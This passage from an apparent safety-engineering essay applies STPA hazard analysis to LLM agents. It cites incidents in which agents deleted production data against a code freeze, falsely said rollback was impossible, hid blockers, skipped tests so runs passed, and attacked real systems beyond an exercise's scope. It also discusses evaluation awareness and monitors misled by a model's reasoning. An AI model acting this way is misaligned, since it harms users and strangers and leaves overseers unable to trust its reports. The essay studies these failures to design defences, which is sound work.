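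The maintenance agent can fall into this gap after a correct check. At 14:00:00 it calls Identify, which returns "test". Ten seconds later the connection drops, and the scaffold reopens it with a default setting that leads to production. No message about this reaches the agent. At 14:00:20 it issues the delete command. The loss scenario is:

*The maintenance agent provides the delete command for records marked "test" while its connection leads to the production database, because the scaffold reopened the connection after the agent had checked it and did not notify the agent.*

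This context contains no false tool result. The connection did lead to the test copy when Identify ran, and the agent's mistake was to assume that it still did. An investigator who compares the context with the tool logs line by line will find no discrepancy. In STPA's terms, the cause is that the agent never received the information that the connection had changed.

If the scaffold runs Identify just before each deletion, it will catch this change but leave a gap of a fraction of a second between the check and the deletion. The engineers can eliminate the gap by putting the check inside the command. The delete tool would send a command that removes the records only if the database's own number matches the test copy's. The database checks the number and removes the records in one operation, so a command that reaches production deletes nothing. This also protects against the false summary,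 because it doesn't depend on what the agent believes. Many other actions, such as sending an email, have no equivalent, so engineers can only shorten the gap.

### Outdated memories

The gap is much longer for agents that keep notes between tasks. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that looks up a friend's payment address from a phone number and saves it. The number later passes to someone else. The next time the user asks, the assistant skips the lookup and pays a stranger.

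In one experiment, researchers gave agents the same tasks six times. In one version, they changed the database after the third time without telling the agents, and in a control version they left it alone. For agents that reused their notes, the change cut the success rate from 83.4% to 18.4%. These agents also took 143 irreversible actions on the wrong target, such as paying the wrong person, compared with one by agents with no memory.

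Ren and Zhang's remedy is to store each note with the facts it rests on and a query to check each fact. Before the agent reuses a note, software runs the queries and rejects the note if any answer has changed. With these checks, agents took one action on a wrong target and succeeded 70.6% of the time after the change, only slightly more than the 68.9% for agents without memory, but each success cost about a quarter less. The researchers wrote these checks for each type of task. When the model wrote its own, agents succeeded 69.3% of the time after the change, and 55.9% on types of task held back for testing.

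Giving notes an expiry date is simpler than checking them, but less effective. In longer sequences with several changes, checking notes and trying to repair the rejected ones succeeded 89.1% of the time, 19 points more than using expiry dates, and cost at least 40% less. An expiry date can only reflect how fast things change on average, so it discards some notes that are still right and keeps others that are already wrong.

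Marking a memory as outdated doesn't help if the software still returns it. *StaleBench* (2026) found that Graphiti, a memory system, invalidates old facts when new ones arrive but by default ignores the invalidation during retrieval.

Sometimes the agent is told of the change but has to work out what follows from it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one obsolete without contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg. Each model was asked whether the user still cycles, given a request that assumes they do, such as one for a bike maintenance plan, and given a request for a commuting plan that mentions neither the cycling nor the injury. The best model got 55.2% right overall. Systems often retrieved the new information and still planned around the old.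 The maintenance agent might similarly read that "the copy went live last night" and not revise its note that the copy is safe to delete from.

### Timestamps and changes during a task

A model could better judge which information to recheck if it knew how old each item was. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested this with conversations that end in a question the agent could answer from an earlier tool result. They varied how much time had passed, asked people whether the agent should answer directly or call the tool again, and kept the 3,016 cases on which people clearly agreed. The score is the average of a model's success rates on cases that need a new tool call and cases that don't, so guessing gives 50%.

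The best of 18 models scored just above 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message. With timestamps, most models called tools more often, even when people saw no need. Stating the elapsed time outright made little difference, so the difficulty wasn't in calculating it. The Qwen3 models' written reasoning included a timestamp less than 4% of the time.

A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples substantially improved advanced reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini but did little for most others. Training on these cases greatly improved the small open-weight models that Cheng and colleagues tried. Newer models may do better without special training, but an engineer should test that before relying on timestamps.

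Results can also arrive while an agent is busy. In *Async-RBench* (2026), a main agent continues working while other agents carry out parts of the task, and the situation may change before they finish. All nine agents tested completed fewer tasks when results arrived one by one than when they arrived in batches. Prompting three of them to rebuild their plan after every result raised their scores for handling new results by only 2.6 to 3.5 points. *STT-Arena* (2026) points out that in many test environments nothing changes unless the agent acts, so these environments can't reveal such weaknesses.

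Models judge the age of information poorly, so the maintenance agent's scaffold should discard old Identify results. A timestamp in the context would help an investigator afterwards even if the model had ignored it.

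## Tool results that the model misreads or ignores

A tool result can be true and up to date when it reaches the agent and still do no good. Leveson and Thomas list this as a cause of its own: the controller receives correct information but misinterprets or ignores it. Their autobrake misinterprets a single signal, a wheel speed of zero. An agent's feedback is mostly free text from many tools, each with its own way of reporting a failure. The maintenance agent could go wrong with it in at least four ways:

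- *It reads an error as success.* The agent starts a backup. The tool returns forty lines of output, one of which is "disk full". The agent notes that the backup is complete and goes on to the deletion.
- *It reads an empty result as absence.* The agent searches for open invoices belonging to the "test" accounts and gets no rows, because the invoices are in a table that its login can't read. It concludes that the accounts have no real customers behind them.
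- *It attaches a result to the wrong object.* The agent has two connections open. Identify returns "test" for one of them, and the agent deletes records over the other.
- *It receives a correct result and keeps its plan.* Identify returns "production". The agent repeats this in its notes and then deletes the records anyway, because deletion was the next item on its list.

An agent that keeps its plan despite a tool result may have believed the result but chosen badly, so the fault may lie outside the process model. Misread and ignored results also need different repairs. If the backup tool returns its status in a fixed field, the scaffold can block the deletion after a failed backup. If the Identify result and the delete call both include the connection's number, the scaffold can catch a mismatch. But rewording a result that the agent already reads correctly is unlikely to help, so the engineers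 would have to block the action.

Empty results deserve more suspicion than they tend to get. Let $p$ be the probability, before the query, that the records are gone, and let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that a query comes back empty even though they exist. Then

$$P(\text{gone} \mid \text{empty}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\varepsilon}$$

Suppose that records present yesterday are gone today one time in 100, and that one query in 50 returns nothing for some other reason, such as a misspelt table name. After an empty result, the probability that the records are gone is only 34%. Repeating the query provides little new evidence, because the same misspelling would produce the same empty result. A different check, such as asking for the size of the whole table, would provide more evidence.

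Agents seem to handle a failure better when a message states it, as in Pakhomov and colleagues' experiment, than when they have to notice it themselves, as in *MIRAGE-Bench*, though the two tests used different models and tasks. An agent can also notice a problem and still fail to act on it. The agent that Okcu and colleagues studied sometimes walked into walls that it could correctly report.

In laboratory studies, the researchers know what the tool returned. Two well-known accidents from July 2025 show how hard this is to find out afterwards.

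### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at a cybersecurity company, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. According to a report excerpted on Slashdot, Gupta wanted to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". Gupta published an account of the session, and a long discussion of it on the forum Hacker News, copied on frontpage, preserves several of the commands and messages. They give this sequence:

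1. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the files.
2. The agent replied that it couldn't rename the folder it was in, and proposed another approach.
3. It issued a command to create the new folder one level up, outside its working directory.
4. It issued a command to move everything there, using a wildcard.
5. It found subfolders still in the old place and tried to move them one by one.
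6. Neither Gupta nor the agent could find the new folder, and the old one was empty.

The explanation came from the agent, which wrote that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently" and that it had misinterpreted its move commands as successful. It also wrote that it couldn't search outside the project directory, so it had no way to check either statement. A news report reprinted by the AI Incident Database omits the word "likely" and states as fact that the folder was never created and that the agent failed to recognise this. The maintenance agent in the previous section similarly dropped the words "looks like" from its summary.

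Gupta's fuller explanation was that moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist on Windows can rename the file instead, so each file might have overwritten the one before. But Gupta admitted knowing almost nothing about Windows commands and writing the analysis with the help of AI. One commenter on frontpage pointed out that the overwriting would have left a single file with the folder's name, and the output shows no such file. Another objected that Windows stops instead of moving several files onto one file name. A third said Windows would have created the folder. The files do seem to have disappeared, but nobody in the discussion established how.

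The uncertainty affects which cause the hazard analysis identifies. If the first command returned an error and the agent overlooked it, the cause is a misread result. If the command failed with no message at all, the cause is missing feedback. The agent's own account combines the two, describing both a silent failure and a misinterpretation. The scaffold may also have lost the message. One commenter had seen coding tools that didn't pass on whether a terminal command had failed, or that cut its output so short that it was useless. An investigator needs the exact text that the scaffold put into the context before blaming the model.

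In each of these versions, the agent acted as if an earlier command had worked and gave another that depended on it. Leveson and Thomas warn about control algorithms that do this, and they describe an accident that followed the same pattern. A Tupolev airliner landing in Moscow in 2012 touched down softly in a crosswind, and its weight-on-wheels switches didn't register the landing. The thrust reversers, which turn engine power into braking force, therefore didn't deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment.

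The failed command did no damage in itself. The damage came from the next one, which was safe only if the first had worked. For Gemini CLI, on the agent's version of events, the unsafe control action would be:

*The agent provides the move command for the project's files while the destination folder does not exist.*

An engineer could prevent this without changing the model. Commenters who tried some of the commands found that if the folder is missing, a backslash after its name makes Windows report the problem and move nothing. On Linux, a command to move several files to a missing folder fails, but a command to move one file renames it and returns a success code. An agent can read every status code correctly and still be wrong about where the file is, because a success code means only that the command ran without an error. A safer tool would check that the folder exists, copy the files,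 compare the copies with the originals, and only then delete the originals.

Similar accidents happened a year later. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), explained a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 deleted users' files. Most involved Codex running with full access and no sandbox. The model tried to point HOME, the variable that holds the location of a user's personal files, to a temporary directory, and then mistakenly deleted the user's real home directory. The explanation doesn't cover how the mistake arose, but it could have happened if the agent set the variable in one command and ran the deletion in another, where the old value still applied.

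### Replit's agent and the deleted database

The other accident is closer to the maintenance example. Replit is a service that builds software from a user's descriptions. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using Replit's agent to build an app. On the ninth day he found that the production database had lost its records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

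Sources other than the agent confirm some of what happened. According to Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development. SaaStr explains that the app's preview and live versions shared one database, which Lemkin hadn't expected. Lemkin had also declared a freeze on all changes and, by his own count, repeated this instruction eleven times in capital letters.

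The rest comes from the agent's messages, which 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes. In one, the agent said that the database now appeared empty and suggested that something had cleared it since Lemkin's last login. Later it wrote that it had panicked when it saw empty query results and had run the command db:push without permission. It had thought this was safe because Drizzle, a library that keeps a database's structure consistent with an app's code, had reported "No changes detected".

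That story fits the categories closely, but it has gaps. In it, the agent took an empty result to mean that the data was absent, then took a message about the structure of the tables as an assurance about the records in them. If the database was already empty when the agent looked, the command that followed can't have destroyed the records. If the records were still there, the queries must have come back empty for some other reason, and the agent gave none. "No changes detected" would normally mean that Drizzle had found nothing to alter, which is an odd message from a command that erases everything. Masad's statement establishes that the agent deleted data, but not which command did so or what the agent had read beforehand. A timestamped log of the database's commands could show both.

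The confession is also weakened by how Lemkin obtained it, because an agent that answers whatever its user asks will also supply a motive when asked for one. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, he asked the agent whether it had deleted the whole database without permission during a freeze, and it agreed and listed its offences. When he asked it to rate the damage, it answered 95 out of 100.

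Commenters in the Gemini discussion disagreed about how useful such explanations are. One suggested writing a false history of the model's actions and asking why it did those things, predicting that it would make up reasons. Another replied that a model can at least reread a long context much faster than a person can, so its guess may show where to look. Both points seem right. An investigator can use the agent's account as a lead but has to check it against the logs, particularly because a model may form a belief only when a question calls for one.

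The freeze is better evidence of information failing to change a plan, although it was an instruction and not a tool result. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin posted on 20 July that users could not enforce a freeze in such services. He wrote that the agent broke the freeze again seconds after that post.

### How the agent's report becomes the supervisor's feedback

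After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback didn't cover databases. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. According to Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, a rollback included database changes. SaaStr said the agent had no access to the documentation on backups and rollback.

So the agent apparently hadn't misread anything about recovery. It lacked the information and made a confident statement in its place. One level up, the same event has a different cause. In an STPA control structure, Lemkin is a controller too: he can instruct the agent, stop it, or roll the system back, and the agent's messages are part of his feedback. The agent had missing information, and Lemkin then received incorrect information. His possible unsafe control action was:

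*The user does not provide the rollback command while the production database lacks its records and a restorable version exists.*

SaaStr writes that the false statement nearly prevented the recovery. Analytics India Magazine repeated it, reporting that nobody could reverse the operation and that the AI's "own logs" confirmed this. These "logs" were apparently screenshots of messages in which the agent described what it had done. A real log would have recorded the commands, but the messages contained only the agent's opinion of their effects.

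The agent's earlier reports had misled Lemkin as well. According to The Register, he complained the day before the deletion that it was hiding bugs behind invented data and reports and misreporting the results of a test. He also said it had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. A supervisor who opens an app and finds plausible records will reasonably infer that the import worked. If the agent invented those records, even inspecting the app directly gives the supervisor false feedback.

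Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge the agent when it reported a deletion. That is sensible, but it works only if the user suspects the right report at the right moment. Replit's changes are more reliable. It began separating development databases from production ones, keeping the agent in development by default, and giving it access to the documentation. Replit's *Data recovery* now offers checkpoint rollback for development databases and point-in-time restore for production ones, with seven days of history on its Core plan. A user who can see the restore points on a screen doesn't have to ask the agent whether they exist.

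A report can also mislead by leaving something out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) says the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". The supervisor ends up with the same false belief whether or not the model meant to deceive, so a hazard analyst doesn't have to decide whether it did.

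Suppose the engineer tells the maintenance agent to compare the "test" records with a list of trial customers before deleting any. The file with the list is missing. The agent reads the error correctly, uses names from an old email instead, and reports, "Checked the records against the trial customers and deleted 212." The report doesn't mention the missing list, so the engineer has no reason to stop the job or restore the data. An analyst who examined only the agent's process model would find nothing wrong.

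Users of other agents describe the same habit. One commenter on frontpage gets nervous whenever Claude announces a different approach, because this usually happens when the task has become impossible and the agent ought to stop and say so. Another described agents that comment out code or mark tests as skipped until the test run passes. The run does pass, but the supervisor learns nothing from it about the code that the skipped tests covered. A third user had added a rule that the agent must justify a change of approach before making it, and thought the rule helped.

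Instructions still leave the report to the agent. The scaffold has the log of tool calls and could write part of the report itself. Listing every failed call would bury the important ones, because agents routinely try a command, get an error and correct it. A simple filter would report a failed call $f$ unless a later call $g$ to the same tool, on the same object, succeeded:

$$\text{report}(f) \iff f.r = \text{error} \;\wedge\; \nexists\, g:\; f \prec g \,\wedge\, g.\mathit{tool} = f.\mathit{tool} \,\wedge\, g.\mathit{obj} = f.\mathit{obj} \,\wedge\, g.r = \text{ok}$$

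The missing customer list would pass this filter and appear in the engineer's report, whatever the agent wrote. A query with a misspelt table name would also appear, even if the agent fixed it on the next attempt, because the filter counts the misspelt table as a different object, so engineers would have to tune the rule. The filter also can't detect a command that returned "ok" but didn't have the intended effect, as may have happened with Gupta's folder. To catch these failures, the scaffold has to check the effect directly, for example by listing the destination folder after a move and including the number of files in the report.

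## Missing information about the situation

A scaffold can check and report only what its designers thought to include. Information that the controller needs may therefore not exist in the design, which is the last of Leveson and Thomas's four causes. An engineer can fix late information by speeding up the channel that carries it, but the design has no channel for information that is missing.

Leveson and Thomas describe a case from the coast of Washington State that fits this cause, though they use it to make a broader point. A rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was stopped. When a ferry carried some of these cars, the devices disabled them. Nobody could drive the cars off, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The devices detected the movement correctly but had no information about whether a thief or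 a ferry was causing it.

### What agents are often not told

People pick up a lot about their situation without anyone stating it. An engineer at a desk knows what day it is and can overhear that a colleague is restoring a backup. A language-model agent has only its training and its context, and designers easily leave out facts that seem obvious to them:

- *Whether the environment is real or a test.* Developers test agents in simulated offices, shops and networks that look as much like real ones as possible.
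- *Whose authority applies.* The engineer may ask for the "test" records to go, but the team that runs the trial programme may own them.
- *The date.* A model's training data ends months before anyone uses it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) includes an example from a simulated task. A model argued that security certificates dated 2026 could not come from the real internet, because it took the real year to be 2025.
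- *What other controllers have done.* Another agent may have started a backup, or an operator may have switched a server off.
- *What cannot be undone.* Replit's agent told its user that a rollback was impossible when it had no documentation on rollbacks.

### Deriving the feedback an agent needs

The Handbook recommends working from responsibility to belief to feedback, which exposes such gaps. The first row below repeats the autobrake example, and the others apply the procedure to the maintenance agent.

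| Responsibility | Belief it depends on | Feedback that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Autobrake: brake after landing | Whether the aircraft has landed | Weight on the wheels |
| Delete only from the test copy | Which database the connection reaches | Identify, run just before the deletion |
| Delete only what the owner has approved | Who owns the records and what they approved | An approval that names the owner, the database and the records |
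| Delete only records past their retention date | Today's date | The server's clock |
| Avoid interfering with other work | What other people and programs are doing to the data | A list of running jobs and recent changes |
| Get confirmation before any permanent loss | Whether anyone could restore the records | The time of the last backup that somebody has successfully restored |
| Act only on systems that are part of the job | Which systems are part of it, and whether they are live | A list of permitted systems, kept outside the agent |

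The agent's two original tools return rows and a count of deletions, neither of which is reliable feedback for any of these beliefs. An analyst can discover this before anyone builds the agent, and without deciding what its process model is. That decision matters later, when the engineers choose where to send the feedback. The date can go into the context as text, but it is safer to record approvals in a monitor that blocks unapproved deletions.

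The procedure can't find a belief if nobody has listed the responsibility behind it. The designers of the anti-theft device presumably never wrote "leave the car alone if a ferry is carrying it". The last row of the table is just as easy to miss, because engineers who set up a test usually assume that the agent can't reach anything outside it.

### Four exercises on the real internet

Leveson and Thomas describe a military test that went wrong for a similar reason. A Navy pilot followed a plan to aim at the aircraft in front and fire a dummy missile. The aircraft's software was designed to choose a different missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software fired a live missile instead. Apparently nobody involved knew the software could do this.

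Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has reported four incidents in which a model went beyond the intended limits of an exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of them in July, and the September assessment added the fourth. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, from a fictional organisation's computers. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. The models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic adds to released models, and each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

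- *Claude Mythos 5* published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model got into a security company's live database. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in order to inspect them. PyPI removed the package within an hour.
- *Claude Opus 4.7* failed to find the flag on its intended target and then discovered a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It downloaded the company's user data and deleted a user's account. Four separate runs attacked the same company.
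- *An internal research model* lost its target when the environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. It searched for the machine, reached the internet and spent roughly 50,000 tokens on whether what it had found was real. It decided that it was in a sealed replica of the internet and broke into neighbouring systems. Eventually it recognised a real company's name and stopped.
- *An early version of Claude Opus 4.6* accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work because of another misconfiguration. After failing to reach the target by permitted means, it broke into an outside party's machine and read one person's private information. Over the run it tried to give up seven more times.

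Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, saying the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation as too strong, because the explanation had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The later analysis separates three things that a loss scenario should also separate.

### The false statement and the missing scope

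The statement about internet access was incorrect information, the first of the Handbook's four causes. It came from people who were themselves mistaken. Anthropic and its evaluation partner thought the environment was isolated, and they evidently had no feedback during the runs that showed otherwise. Anthropic found the first three incidents afterwards by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, so the fourth incident, which took place in January 2026, was not found until August.

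The prompts also never specified which systems the model was allowed to attack, and the research model was apparently not told that its target would shut down after a day. This information would have been missing even if the statement about the internet had been true.

Opus 4.7's incident shows how much the missing scope mattered. The model didn't think it was in a simulation. When researchers paused its transcript during the attack and asked whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time. But when they asked whether it had permission to access the system, it also said yes 75% of the time. It had inferred permission because it could reach the site and the names matched.

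The researchers then edited the transcript, let the model continue, and measured how often it acted against the real site:

| Information added to the transcript | Runs in which the model acted against the site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

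More evidence that the company was real made no difference, since the model already accepted that. Information about permission changed its behavior, and nearly all the activity that remained after the notice was read-only. A clear statement of scope would therefore probably have prevented most of the harm in this incident. The maintenance agent could make the same mistake by treating a working connection as permission to use it.

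### Evidence that the models discounted

The false statement explains less of what Mythos 5 did, because the model received much evidence against it. Anthropic showed each tool result from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly labelled the evidence that way only three times, or about 1% of the time. In 72% of cases it described the results as part of the simulation, and in the rest it didn't address the question. For the research model's period of deliberation, the corresponding figures were 66% out of context and 31% in the run.

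Part of this difference is reasonable. The copies hadn't received the statement that there was no internet access, and a controller with good grounds for a belief should need more evidence to give it up. Bayes' rule shows how much more. If the pieces of evidence $e_1$ to $e_n$ are independent, then

$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}{P(\text{simulated} \mid e_1,\dots,e_n)} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{simulated})} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(e_i \mid \text{real})}{P(e_i \mid \text{simulated})}$$

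Suppose the model starts out 99% sure that everything is simulated, and each sign of reality is only twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent signs would raise the odds that it is on the real internet from 1 to 99 to 128 to 99, making that the more likely explanation. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions. Their results weren't independent, but they should still have shifted its view considerably.

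A model can avoid this conclusion by assuming that the simulation is perfect. Every result is then equally likely whether the environment is simulated or real, so no evidence can count against the belief that it is simulated. The research model made this assumption with its "sealed replica", and Mythos 5 did so by treating the security companies that installed its package as scripted actors.

Mythos 5's answers also changed as its run went on. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. The figure had dropped to about 15% by action 250, and it fell to nearly zero after the scaffold first compacted the context. After the second compaction, it rose to about 40%. No new evidence about the environment explains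 this rise, so the summary from that compaction may have changed the model's belief.

Anthropic also looked for the belief in the model's activations, using a tool that translates them into ordinary sentences. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, the activations carried a signal that it was real. The tool can invent things, and Anthropic treats the result as only weakly suggestive. But an analyst who treats the written reasoning as the process model would record "simulated" for all 234 actions, while one who relies on activations would have doubts about 44.

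The model's account of its situation could also mislead a supervisor. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see Mythos 5's reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed that reasoning. A monitor for the maintenance agent should therefore use the tool calls and their results to judge a deletion before it reads the agent's explanation.

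### Continuing despite the possibility of harm

Correcting the belief didn't reliably fix the model's behaviour. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, researchers edited the transcript to include signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, the same as before.

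Only a flat statement that the host was live on the public internet changed this. The model then never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Apparently, Mythos 5 could act on the fact that the host was live only when it was certain, even if it already thought this was quite likely.

Its own stated probabilities were already high enough to justify stopping. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1–2%. Let $p$ be the probability that the target is real, $H$ the harm if it is, and $B$ the benefit of finishing the exercise if it isn't. Continuing is worthwhile only if

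$$(1-p)\,B > p\,H$$

At 5%, this requires the harm to be less than 19 times the benefit. The benefit was a flag in a practice exercise, and the possible harm was an attack on strangers' computers.

The effect of reminders faded quickly. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a message limiting the task to the named systems was the last item in the context, but 40% of the time once it had taken three more turns. Anthropic suspects that a model's own recent activity gives it a kind of momentum. An instruction at the start of a 30-hour run is much further back than three turns, so a scaffold should repeat the limits right before a risky action or, better still, enforce them.

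Anthropic calls this willingness to continue "recklessness." It is a flaw in either the process model or the control algorithm, depending on what counts as the language model's rule for making decisions.

A second case makes it harder to blame the false statement alone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise and deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it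 said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, but these were most prominent in Mythos 5.

Newer models did better in a simulated exercise that Anthropic built itself, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated. That was true, so their rates are hard to interpret.

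### When an agent suspects a test during real work

In Anthropic's four incidents, the operators introduced the idea that the exercise was cut off from the real world. An agent can also suspect a test when nobody has mentioned one and the work is real. Researchers use "evaluation awareness" to mean a model's recognition that it is being tested. They mostly measure it in tests, where the suspicion is correct, so their figures don't show how often models mistake real work for a test.

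In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave models simulated work as research assistants at an AI company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 12.7% without written reasoning and 17.1% with it.

They also tested whether models could tell real work from simulated work. They took logs of AISI staff using the coding agent Claude Code, had a language model summarise the tasks, and ran the same tasks again with simulated users and tool results. Models then compared a real transcript with a simulated one and picked the one more likely to be a test. Most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. The models were better at recognising the artificial scenarios about sabotaging research. So a model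 that suspects a test during routine work may be reacting to an unusual task, and real work also includes unusual tasks.

Later models seem to consider the possibility far more often. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers the institute's tests of models before their release. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, though this figure doesn't measure how often it believed this or acted on it. The tests measured properties that allow monitors to catch an agent's misbehaviour. The accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, concludes that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

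A measure closer to behaviour is the share of Anthropic's audit transcripts in which a model's activations appeared to connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that this share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed those choices, or in which direction. A model might be more careful when it suspects a test, or it might treat the test as harmless and take risks.

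For the maintenance agent, the second possibility is the dangerous one. The production database contains accounts named "test", neat trial data and a request to delete everything, which could easily resemble a safety test. The loss scenario is:

*The maintenance agent provides the delete command for records marked "test" while its connection leads to the production database, because it takes the situation for a simulated exercise and the design gives it no way to find out.*

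Adding "This is a real system" to the context doesn't help the model distinguish a real system from a test once people who build realistic tests write the same sentence. Anthropic's guidance for Claude is to behave as if the consequences may be real even when it suspects a test. An agent that followed this guidance wouldn't need to know whether the system was real. Mythos 5 often didn't behave that way, so the engineers should also rely on protections that work the same in both situations, such as a delete command that checks the database's own number.

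### Whether agents notice the gap and ask

An agent that detects missing information could request it from someone or stop. In Zhang and colleagues' 2025 tests, when the models lacked the name of a department, one requested it from the user and another made up an answer.

Anthropic's 2026 experiments measured how often models' reasoning addressed one kind of missing information, whether they had permission. When researchers replayed key moments of Opus 4.7's attack, its reasoning addressed who owned the system or had authorised the attack in only 1.5% of runs. The early Opus 4.6's reasoning never addressed authorisation. Yet when researchers asked Opus 4.7 who had granted permission and whether that permission extended to a real company's system, the model acknowledged every time that the permission did not.

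A scaffold could instead require the maintenance agent to name, before a deletion, the person who approved it and the database that the approval covers. The wording matters because Opus 4.7 usually answered yes when asked only whether it had permission. The scaffold should also check the answer against an approval on file, since an agent can invent a name as easily as it can invent a department.

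Noticing that information is missing doesn't always prevent a false belief. The research model investigated whether its surroundings were real, but when Anthropic replayed that period, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. When researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence of the real internet, it interpreted the evidence correctly and left those targets alone, but it then always looked for other targets that might be simulated.

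The same model behaved very differently when researchers told it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. When they replayed the run from the point where the model discovered that its target was gone, it quit within four turns every time. When they started from the later point where it had been debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns 40% of the time. The option to stop is therefore most useful early, before the agent has found another way to continue.

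Nobody was available to answer questions in these runs, so they show whether a model will stop, but not whether it would ask a user for help. The maintenance agent should be able to do both. Its scaffold could provide one tool that sends a question to the database's owner and another that ends the job with the reason "not enough information". The engineers would have to test these tools as carefully as the delete command. The early Opus 4.6 tried to stop as soon as it recognised that its task was impossible, but its command to stop failed.

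## Whether STPA needs a specified decision rule

An agent that has all the facts it needs can still do harm. An analyst would then suspect its control algorithm, the rule a controller uses to select actions. An engineer can read the autobrake's rule in its code, but nobody wrote a rule for when the maintenance agent should delete records. Whatever rule it follows was learned in training and is spread across its weights. If STPA only works on controllers whose rule somebody specified, an analyst can't apply all of it to this agent.

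### Where the method refers to the rule

The first three steps, which identify losses and hazards, draw the control structure and identify unsafe control actions, don't involve how a controller decides. Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action provably complete. The list needs no decision rule because a controller either gives a command or withholds it, and a command it gives can be wrong for the conditions, in its timing or in its duration.

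Leveson and Thomas further divide commands that are wrong for the conditions into those that are never safe in those conditions, those that are too strong or too weak, and those that go in the wrong direction. The maintenance agent's delete command is too strong if its search condition matches more records than the engineer meant to delete. If the agent also had a tool for copying data between the two databases, it could copy in the wrong direction and overwrite production with test data. An analyst can write down both entries before anyone has chosen a language model.

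The fourth step does refer to the rule. A controller may give an unsafe command because it has physically failed, because another controller gave it an unsafe input, because its process model is flawed, or because its control algorithm is inadequate. Leveson and Thomas list three sources of an inadequate algorithm:

- Somebody implemented the specified algorithm incorrectly.
- The specified algorithm is itself flawed.
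- The specified algorithm becomes inadequate over time, through changes or degradation.

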